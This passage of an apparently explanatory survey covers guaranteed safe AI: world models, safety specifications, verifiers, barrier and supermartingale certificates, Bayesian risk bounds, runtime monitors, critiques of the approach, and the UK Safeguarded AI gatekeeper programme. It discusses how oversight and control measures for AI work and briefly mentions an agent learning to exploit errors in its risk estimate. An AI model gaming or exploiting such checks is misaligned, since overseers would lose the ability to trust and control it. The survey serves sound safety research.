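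However, the scores need not be meaningful to affect cooperation. When the prompt stated that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, mostly discounted it. These two still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. When models rated their own similarity to other models, they also tended to give high scores, even to those that had answered a set of difficult exam questions quite differently.

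### What the substitutes guarantee

| What the agent relies on | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|
| A proof | DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, if its formal system is sound. |
| A simulation | GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, and with its own copy always. |
| A language model's reading of code or prose | Nothing. Researchers can only measure how often the reading is right. |
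| Coupled numbers | Selfish learners that start near the midpoint first move towards cooperation if the coupling is strong enough. |
| A belief about the opponent | The agent cooperates only if the belief meets its caution level. The belief may be misleading. |
| A similarity score | Nothing, unless the score reflects how the opponent will play. |

None of these papers describes a deployed system that uses its method. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a charity could publish the code of an AI system that manages its donations, so that others could respond to it, but said it was not obvious how such schemes would work in practice. Duclaux and colleagues think their theory needs much more work before it applies to realistic settings, especially to large neural networks. They hope that research into how networks work internally will identify features that other agents can reason about.

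Designers can also encourage AI agents to cooperate without having them inspect each other. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde compares several ways to do this on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation. Six language models averaged 0.07 with no help, 0.59 when they met the same partners repeatedly, and 0.80 when they could agree on contracts that moved payoffs between them depending on what each one did.

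## Proving an AI system safe relative to a world model

The filter on the water tank stops a neural network from causing an overflow, although nobody needs to know how the network works. Guaranteed safe AI extends this idea to far more capable systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define the approach by three parts, all of which the tank example already has:

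- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the tank, it consists of the facts about the inlet, the sensor and the pipes.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. Here, the level must never exceed 100 litres.
- The *verifier* produces a guarantee, ideally a proof certificate, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the tank, this is the proof by induction.

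The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss a serious fault and conditions may change after the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles on similar roads. That estimate may no longer hold once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

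In the formal definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt, to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is in an acceptable range.

### Options for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so a level 3 world model does not correspond to a level 3 verifier.

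| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
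| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
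| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same eventual coverage, with likely failures first |
| 8 | | | Tests with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

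Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and they know exactly what they have assumed. Nobody can do this for a whole economy. A learned model can cover more, but machine learning systems are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Building the model from physics would require immense computing power, and physics alone would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

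People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. For example, a car's world model could allow a pedestrian either to stop or to keep walking, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe in both cases. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, explains that such a model can be accurate without being exact. But allowing for more behaviours means that the verifier will reject some plans that are actually safe. If the model let pedestrians do anything at all, the verifier might never allow the car to drive.

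A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough when there is a formal proof, since people can trust a proof they don't understand if they understand the short program that checks it. But a strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model, because even with a perfect proof about a black-box simulator, people would still not know whether the simulator resembles the world.

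### Where the check can sit

A verifier can examine a trained policy before anyone uses it. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) divide a task such as crossing a building with nine rooms into shorter trips. For each trip, they train a neural policy together with a certificate that gives a minimum chance of success. If a route has three trips, each with at least a 99% chance of success from wherever the previous one ended, the whole route has at least a 97% chance. Any retraining changes the policy and requires a new proof.

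A safety filter checks each proposed action instead, so it works with any controller. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that tests the action, a fallback controller that can keep the system safe, and a rule for overriding unsafe proposals. Some filters switch to the fallback only at the last moment, which interferes as little as possible but can make a vehicle jerk back and forth. Others choose the safe action closest to the one proposed, which gives smoother motion. Either way, the check must finish before the next action is due.

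The check can also apply to something the AI system produces, such as code or a chip design. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, that a language model could translate a program from C into Rust, and the verifier would have to show that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one has no security flaws of certain kinds. People can then use the new program without running the language model. This approach works only for knowledge that somebody can turn into an artefact. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, compares this limit to that of a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not the way they recognise their own mother.

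*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applied such a check to chip designs, using a neural network as the certificate. A chip can break the kind of rule being checked only by passing through certain marked states infinitely often. The network gives every state a number that never rises from one step to the next and falls after each marked state. Since the number can't fall forever, no run can break the rule. A solver checks these conditions for every possible step, so the proof doesn't depend on trusting the network. If the solver finds an exception, the network is trained further. On 194 standard problems, the method solved on average 11% more than the leading commercial tool at any time limit under five hours.

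### A risk budget for 100 steps

Suppose a hospital robot needs 100 steps to deliver medicine. According to the world model, each step has at most a 0.01% chance of injuring someone, whatever happened in the earlier steps. The specification allows a 2% chance of injury over the whole delivery.

As with the error budget for self-modifying agents, the verifier can add up the separate chances:

100 × 0.0001 = 0.01

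The total risk is at most 1%, so the plan passes. If the steps were independent and each carried the full 0.01% risk, the exact total would be 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 0.995%, so adding the risks overestimates the total only slightly.

The limit of 0.0001 has to hold everywhere the plan could take the robot. An average over the whole hospital would not be enough, because the route might go through a crowded ward where each step is ten times as risky. One hundred steps there would give a limit of 10%, and the plan would fail.

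A plan with 250 steps would fail too, since its limit is 2.5%. The true risk might still be below 2%, but this calculation cannot show that. At 10,000 steps, the sum reaches 100%, so the limit is useless.

### Certificates for any number of steps

Adding up the worst cases ignores that a good controller steers away from danger. A *barrier function* takes this into account. It gives each state of the system a number, which is zero or more for a set of safe states and negative for every other state.

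Take a car heading for a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed in metres per second, and suppose the brakes can take off 1 metre per second every second. The car needs v²/2 metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/2

At 2 metres per second, the car needs 2 metres to stop. If the wall is 3 metres away, h is 1 and the car is safe. If the wall is 1.5 metres away, h is −0.5 and braking can no longer prevent a crash.

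To prove that the car can always stay safe, the verifier only has to check the boundary, where h is zero. With the brakes fully on, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance both shrink at v metres per second. Their difference h therefore stays at zero, and the car stops just as it reaches the wall. Wang and colleagues derive the general rule from a theorem by Mitio Nagumo. If h is smooth and meets a technical condition on the boundary, it is enough that at every point on the boundary some available action keeps h from falling. This check replaces a search through every possible future path.

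Finding a barrier function gets harder as systems become more complicated. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Wang and colleagues also explain, calculates how far from danger the system can stay from each starting state if the controller always acts as well as possible. This gives the largest possible safe set, but the standard numerical method suits only systems with few variables, such as a car described by five numbers for its position, heading, speed and rate of turn. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate the function. A trained network proves safety only once someone has checked that it meets the conditions everywhere. Wang and colleagues warn that the word "certificate", as their field uses it, does not imply that this check is quick.

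Random systems need a different kind of function, called a *supermartingale*, whose average value never rises from one step to the next. Imagine a robot six steps from the edge of a platform that extends without limit in the other direction. Each minute, the robot moves one step away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one step towards it with probability 1/3. Let V be 1 at the start, halve with every step away from the edge, and double with every step towards it. On average V stays the same, because

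2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1

At the edge, V is 2⁶, or 64. If the robot had more than a 1 in 64 chance of ever reaching the edge, those cases alone would push the average of V above 1, which is impossible. The chance of falling off is therefore at most 1/64, or about 1.6%, however long the robot runs. This meets a 2% specification. Adding up the worst-case risk of each move could not have proved this, because a robot one step from the edge has a 1 in 3 chance of falling at its next move.

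In general, if V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, and is at least λ wherever there is danger, the chance of harm is at most 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues also require V to fall on average by a fixed amount at each step until the robot reaches its target or a dangerous state, so it cannot wander forever. They prove a tighter limit than 1/λ for such certificates. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to work on control systems and software in the 1960s. They stress that the guarantee depends on the world model. In the platform example, it fails if the true probability of stepping away from the edge is lower than 2/3.

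*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, for a class of stochastic systems over a fixed period, a polynomial certificate exists whenever the system is safe with some margin. Finding that certificate can still take a lot of computing. A trained controller may also not be safe enough to certify, and a failed attempt may give designers little idea of what to change. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore trains the controller and its certificate together.

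### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger proposal

All these methods give a guarantee for one system at a time. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) called for proofs throughout society's infrastructure. It proposed that every powerful AI system in use should be proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would check each proof and block any code without one. The computer scientist George Necula had introduced proof-carrying code in the 1990s for simpler properties of programs.

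In one of their examples, a terrorist group tries to use AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was harmless, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not take off to spread it. AI could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker, and people would keep control of the specifications. The checker can be small. The one for Metamath, a library of formal proofs, has 300 lines of Python.

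Tegmark and Omohundro expected most of this software to be ordinary code, because they considered neural networks too messy to verify. They expected neural networks to discover useful algorithms and other AI tools to convert these into code.

They called this the only path to controllable AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Their argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

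In principle, the safety of a fully described machine can be proved or disproved, because a proof could check every state the machine can reach. But even 100 bits of memory have about 10^30 possible states, so the shortest proof may be too long to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Even a successful proof covers only what the description of the machine and its surroundings includes.

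Both men also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is more modest. It accepts upper bounds on the probability of harm and, in some cases, estimates that merely improve with more computation. It allows a neural network to keep running behind a verifier, and recommends combining proofs with testing and other methods. But in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark still uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

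Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that existing DNA synthesisers and drones do not come with such proofs, though the proofs would be worth a great deal of money. This is good evidence that such proofs were impractical when he wrote in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the proposal relies on AI to do work that was too expensive for people to do.

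### How much comes from earlier alignment research

Like a Gödel machine, a guaranteed safe AI system must have a proof before it acts. But its checker stays fixed and never has to verify its own reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise, as with the tank's filter. The closest earlier design is the simpler of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating systems, which has a fixed replacement mechanism.

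Despite these similarities, the papers on guaranteed safe AI give little support for the idea that it descends from MIRI's research. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the first system to separate the three parts was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. Their survey of related work covers learning theory, software verification, automated planning and safety engineering, among other fields. Dalrymple, who worked on the approach at a British government research agency, also credits Eric Drexler's proposal to build safe AI out of separate parts.

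Their references include a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky on AI systems that accept correction, and a post by Kosoy on modelling uncertainty, but nothing on Löb's theorem, tiling or Gödel machines. Tegmark and Omohundro trace their own approach to their earlier talks and a 2013 paper by Omohundro, who also thanks Yudkowsky, Critch and Kumar for helpful discussions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents the approach as safety engineering and denies that it is meant to solve agent foundations, the field MIRI's work belonged to.

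The two lines of research therefore share some people and the demand for proof before action, but most of the methods came from control theory and software verification. Kosoy's work is a partial exception. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions her infra-Bayesian probabilities, which allow for several probability distributions at once, as one way to build cautious world models. These came from the turn to learning theory, not from the earlier work on proof-based agents.

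A fixed checker can also be too strict. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that if a system never makes a false claim, and people assume it never does, it will fail on some problems that a person can easily and provably solve. A checker with this limitation would reject some plans that people could see were safe. This makes the overall system less useful but no more dangerous, as long as the fallback is harmless.

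### Writing down what counts as harm

A specification for the tank needs one number. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because the effects of advice depend on countless facts about the person who follows it. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also base the specification on something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may stop working once a capable system optimises for it.

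Their appendix defines harm formally. It gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a robot gives a patient a medicine that leads to an outcome with a utility of 0.6, when another medicine would have led to 0.9. The robot harmed the patient if the default utility is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5, even though the patient's condition is the same in both cases. Most disagreements about what counts as harm thus become disagreements about the default and the utilities. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point and admit that it would be very difficult to use in a complex world model.

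Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework has not solved the safety problem, only "moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working directly on what could go wrong.

Supporters reply that most approaches to AI safety need a stated goal, and that outsiders can at least inspect a written specification and object to it. This is an advantage over preferences hidden in a trained network, but a written specification can still be wrong.

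Their better replies reduce what the specification has to cover. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that some valuable properties are easy to state, for example, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but a rule against hitting one is much easier to write.

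*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests specifying which states a system must stay out of, without describing everything people value. A powerful controller might only have to keep the system in states from which a simpler, trusted controller can bring it back to safety. A specification can also forbid more than necessary. For instance, a DNA synthesiser could rule out new human viruses by refusing any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but nobody would have to define disease. The paper accepts that chatbots are a poor fit for this approach, because natural language is too open-ended.

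These replies work well for power grids and software but are less convincing for some applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, such as a household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans". Its designers might prove that it never moves quickly near a person or pushes with more than a set force. That would prevent many injuries, but a robot that met both limits could still hand someone the wrong pills.

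## Checking that the world model is right

The hospital robot's plan passed because, according to its world model, each step has at most a 0.0001 chance of injuring someone, which limits the risk over 100 steps to 1%. Suppose the true chance is 0.0005, perhaps because the floors are often wet. The risk over the whole delivery is then

1 − 0.9995^100 ≈ 0.049

or nearly 5%, more than twice the 2% that the specification allows. The proof is still valid. It establishes only that if each step carries a risk of at most 0.0001, the total is at most 1%.

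No proof inside the model can reveal the mistake. The figure 0.0001 is one of the axioms, and a proof checker confirms only that each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines. It would accept the same proof whether the hospital's floors were dry or wet, so someone has to inspect the floors to find out which they are.

Designers can allow for error in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001, a plan of 100 steps gets a guarantee of only about 90%, even with a perfect proof. To lose no more than 1% to model error for the same plan, the designers would need an ε of about 0.0001. But ε is also a claim about the world, so they have to estimate it from evidence.

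### Starting from physics and engineering

Evidence for a world model can come from laws and measurements that physicists and engineers have already tested. These laws hold only under certain conditions, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification also require the system to stay within those conditions at all times.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, built a model of this kind for a small racing car and then drove the real car. A neural network steered it around a corner between two hallways, using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays. The researchers modelled the car's motion with a standard set of equations that works reasonably well below 5 metres per second, about twice this car's top speed. They modelled the sensor by using geometry to calculate how far each ray should travel before it hits a wall.

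Their verifier tried to prove that the car would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for 7 seconds if it started anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide. It could handle only about 40 of the 1,081 rays in a full scan, so most of the networks used 21. The researchers trained twelve networks that used 21 rays, using two methods, DDPG and TD3, and the verifier completed the proof for seven of them. Each network then drove the car ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then with nothing covered.

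| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, nothing covered |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, trained with DDPG (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Verified, trained with TD3 (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Not verified (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The two verified DDPG networks crashed in 18 of their 20 runs in the unmodified hallway. In the model, every ray comes back from the nearest wall, but in the real hallway shiny surfaces deflected some rays, so the sensor reported open space where there was a wall. The equations of motion and the geometry were good enough, but the model left out reflections. Building a model on known laws protects engineers from mistakes in the parts they include, but they can still leave something out.

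Even with the surfaces covered, the verified networks crashed in 6 of 70 runs, although the proofs had ruled out crashes. The networks that the verifier could not handle did about as well, so in this test a proof did not indicate a safer car. Verification did give a useful warning, because the verifier had to divide the starting strip into pieces 2 mm wide for the two networks that later failed, compared with 5 mm for the other five. Ivanov and colleagues take this as a sign that small changes in the input could greatly affect the steering.

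### Testing predictions against data

After the crashes, the researchers deleted five rays near the corner in their simulation. The simulated cars then crashed in much the same way, and one of the verified DDPG networks was safe in only 24% of runs. Comparing the model with real scans beforehand could have exposed the problem. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) compares real and simulated scans from matching positions for the same kind of car. Correcting the model would have prevented a misleading certificate but would not have made the car safe, because Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that handled the missing rays.

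The car takes ten scans a second, so testers have plenty of data about its sensor but little about rare injuries. If the hospital robot's true risk of injuring someone is 0.0005 per step, it has a 61% chance of completing ten deliveries without hurting anyone. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.0001 per step, testers would need to observe about 300 deliveries without an injury. If the risk were exactly 0.0001, the robot would injure three people on average in that many deliveries. Testers therefore have to measure the things that lead to injuries, such as braking distances, and rely on the model for the rest.

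Good predictions in ordinary conditions may also be the wrong evidence of safety. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To judge whether a vehicle is safe, engineers need to know what will happen to it when visibility falls or a sensor gets worse. A model can predict everyday traffic well without capturing these causal effects.

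### Learned models with certified errors

Developers usually report a learned model's average error on test cases, which guarantees nothing about a particular new case. In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) uses symmetry to get such a guarantee. Suppose a robot arm pushes a box across a level table. If someone turns the whole scene by 90 degrees, the result also turns by 90 degrees and is otherwise the same. If a network has this symmetry built into its design, its prediction error is exactly as large in the turned scene as in the original, even if the training data contained no turned scenes.

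Symmetries can also be combined. One of Wang's tests had six symmetries, each of which could be applied or not, and checking those six covered all 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

The guarantee holds only if the real system has the symmetry, so it fails if the table slopes. The guarantee also keeps the error constant across directions but doesn't limit its size, so a model that misplaces the box by 20 cm in one direction will do so in every direction.

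If the symmetry is only approximate, the errors in the two scenes differ, and in a chaotic system the difference grows exponentially. If it starts at 1 mm and doubles every second, it is more than a metre after ten seconds. A starting difference ten times smaller would delay this by only 3.3 seconds.

Wang tested the idea on Lorenz-96, a simplified simulation of the atmosphere with 40 variables arranged in a ring. A network with the ring's symmetry learned almost exactly how fast errors grow. An ordinary network trained on the same amount of data overestimated the fastest growth rate by a factor of about three. Wang then used each network's growth rates to decide when to take new measurements. The number of measurements available was fixed, and the forecasts were the same in both cases. The forecasts broke the error limit 10% of the time (the median over 20 trials) with the symmetric network's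 schedule and 63% of the time with the ordinary network's schedule, which used up its measurements too quickly.

The ordinary network could close the gap with extra calibration data, so symmetry mainly reduces the amount of data needed. Lorenz-96 is symmetric by construction, but a hospital has no comparable symmetry that would let a test in an empty corridor count as a test in a crowded ward.

### Allowing for more than one model

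When nobody knows which figure is right, the verifier can use a range. If the robot's risk per step is somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.0005, the verifier should assume 0.0005. The 100-step plan then has a limit of 5% and fails, but a 40-step route would pass with a limit of 2%. These limits are guaranteed only if the true risk per step is within the range.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to choose the range from data. The method starts with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the theories that predicted the data well. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

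Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others may outvote that member. Taking the highest estimate would be safe, but a long list of theories will usually include some absurdly pessimistic ones. The method therefore takes the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. For the hospital robot, the list might look like this:

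| Theory | Probability given the data | Combined with those above | Risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.0001 |
| B | 30% | 90% | 0.0002 |
| C | 8% | 98% | 0.0005 |
| D | 2% | 100% | 0.01 |

If α is 0.05, theory D is excluded because 2% is less than 5%, and the highest remaining estimate is 0.0005 per step. If α is 0.01, D is kept and the highest estimate rises to 0.01 per step. The limit for 100 steps is then 100%, so the robot cannot set off.

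If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory will stay on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the method cannot underestimate the harm. The proof resembles the one for the robot on the platform. On average, 1 divided by the true theory's current probability never rises, so the chance that this number ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

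High confidence requires a very small α, though. Suppose each of the four theories started out with a probability of 25%. To be 99% sure of keeping the true one, the designers need an α below 0.0025, which brings back theory D and stops the robot. With α at 0.05, the confidence guaranteed by the theorem is less than 80%.

Bengio and colleagues also have a simpler rule for data that come independently from a fixed source. It uses the theory with the largest product of probability and estimated harm. With enough data, the rule never underestimates the harm, but the theorem does not specify how much data is needed.

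Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. If no theory on the list allows for wet floors, even the theory that best fits the data may underestimate the risk. Nobody knows the true theory's prior probability, so designers cannot be sure that their α is small enough. They would also have to approximate the probabilities, probably with neural networks. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of such approximations as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

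They tested the method on a simulated game in which an agent plays one of ten slot machines on each of up to 25 turns. If a payout exceeds a certain amount, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. The agent has to learn which of about a thousand possible rules determines the payouts. Across 10,000 games, a very small α blocked almost every action. An α close to 1 led to frequent explosions, and the method then usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. At values in between, the method was sometimes better and sometimes worse than simply averaging over the possible rules. These results are sobering because the game satisfied the method's main assumption that the true rule is among those the agent considers.

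### Watching for surprises

A monitor can keep testing the model while the system runs. Suppose the robot's model predicts that 99% of its stops will take less than 30 cm, and 4 of the first 20 take longer. If the model were right, the chance of four or more long stops would be about 1 in 23,000. A result that unlikely is grounds for the monitor to switch to a simpler, more cautious controller, possibly before anyone gets hurt.

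Monitoring can help with models that have no proof of accuracy. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers represented the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate this is, but a monitor could detect if real bounces started to differ from simulated ones.

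A monitor can detect a wrong model only from what its sensors show, and it may do so too late to prevent an injury. At top speed, the racing car moves 24 cm between scans. If a monitor waited for a second strange scan before acting, the car could use up most of its 30 cm margin.

The simpler controller also needs a guarantee. In the arrangement described earlier, where a powerful controller may act as long as a simpler one could still restore safety, the verifier only has to check a step or two ahead. Errors have little time to build up over so short a prediction, but the prediction still comes from a model. If the model is wrong about wet floors, it may also be wrong about how quickly the simpler controller can stop. Some systems also have no safe state nearby. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in flight the way a delivery robot can stop in a corridor.

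Runtime monitoring is useful even when a system has a safety guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks that model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, replying to the defence of guaranteed safe AI, was therefore too harsh in calling monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But the safety of the whole system then depends on how reliably the monitor detects errors, which designers have to find out largely by testing.

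### Dickson's case against modelling the world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that for the most serious threats from AI, nobody will soon have a model accurate enough to support a strong guarantee. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proofs covered the computer's design, not the landing. By one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

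Living things are even harder to model. Dickson thought that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also requires data on the starting state. When scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. For society, even deciding what to model is hard. For example, whether a chatbot's answer misleads people depends on who reads it and where they repeat it.

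One reply is that Dickson asks for more precision than safety requires. Under the rule mentioned earlier, for example, a synthesiser refuses any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the model would need to cover only how those proteins interact with a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. This is a far smaller task than simulating a body, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson pointed out that someone could also use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

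Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe DNA synthesisers with Tegmark, answered that the machine would not need to judge which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers would then have to model a machine instead of a human body. This is the stronger answer, but the board could still make mistakes, and researchers would have to wait for it to approve every new sequence. Someone would also have to check that the laboratory machine matches the one in the proof. Supporters suggest cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware for this.

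Martinez Suñe objected that guaranteed safe AI aims for a known limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. Dickson replied that a synthesiser with even a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be of little use. Dickson also suspected that a trustworthy estimate of 50% would need almost as detailed a model as a near-certain estimate.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is inconclusive because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. The attacker's knowledge might also be spread through a neural network that nobody can interpret.

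Supporters say the approach suits only some problems. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends it where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate, as in electrical grids and supply chains. A grid operator can often predict the total demand of a million households without knowing what any one household will do. The article describes the approach as a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do.

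Robots and vehicles fall between these extremes, and their designers can sometimes change the surroundings to fit the model. When Ivanov and colleagues covered the shiny surfaces, the verified networks completed 64 of 70 runs safely, compared with 47 with nothing covered. A hospital could likewise keep its floors dry or give the robot its own corridor, but nobody can simplify a city's traffic or a human body to the same degree.

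## How the UK's Safeguarded AI programme pursued provable safety

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. Its director, David Dalrymple, was first author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. He planned to build tools for proving AI systems safe and show that they worked on a valuable real problem. The problems ARIA considered included electrical grids and supply chains. Dalrymple hoped this work would persuade governments and companies to require such proofs for powerful AI. By the end of 2026, ARIA had cancelled one part of the plan and redirected another, mostly because AI was improving faster than Dalrymple had expected.

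### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, proposed a *gatekeeper* that would let an AI system act only after a proof about its behaviour. The proof would have to cover an infinite set of plausible starting conditions and show that in each one the chance of an unsafe outcome was below a stated limit. Existing AI models would do much of the work, in several specially trained versions:

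1. Some versions help experts write a world model and a safety specification. People review every change, as programmers do with shared code.
2. Further training turns another version into a neural network that does the job, such as balancing a grid, and that a verifier can handle.
3. Another version searches for a proof that this network meets the specification.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, tests the resulting certificate. If it passes, operators can put the network to work.

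One sample specification limits the chance that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing to 1 in 10,000. A controller that causes such an injury in 3 of every 100,000 runs of the world model would pass, but one that does so in 20 would fail, even if it prevented 5,000 other injuries, because the rule counts only the harm caused. The rule also requires a definition of "doing nothing", which is not obvious for a grid that always needs someone to control it.

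Dalrymple divided the programme into three parts and matched each to a doubt that he wanted to answer.

| Part | The doubt | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling languages and tools | Nobody can specify formally what safety means in the real world. | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | Training a system that provably meets a specification costs too much to compete. | A controller that has proved risk limits and, in simulation, beats uncertified ones on performance and resilience |
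| Applications | Nobody would use such a system when ordinary AI is available. | An organisation that uses one in its daily operations |

The tools had to connect models from different fields. A lockdown changes electricity demand, for example, so a grid model may need results from an epidemic model. One model might describe smooth changes with equations while the other describes chance events. Dalrymple wanted a common language for both that could also express uncertainty that a single probability can't represent.

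He also had a political aim. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he considered whether the main players in AI would agree to use superhuman systems only behind quantitative safety guarantees. Agreement could be an equilibrium if the safer route reduced the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in less than 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A successful demonstration would help convince the players that the safer route could do both.

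### What the funded teams produced

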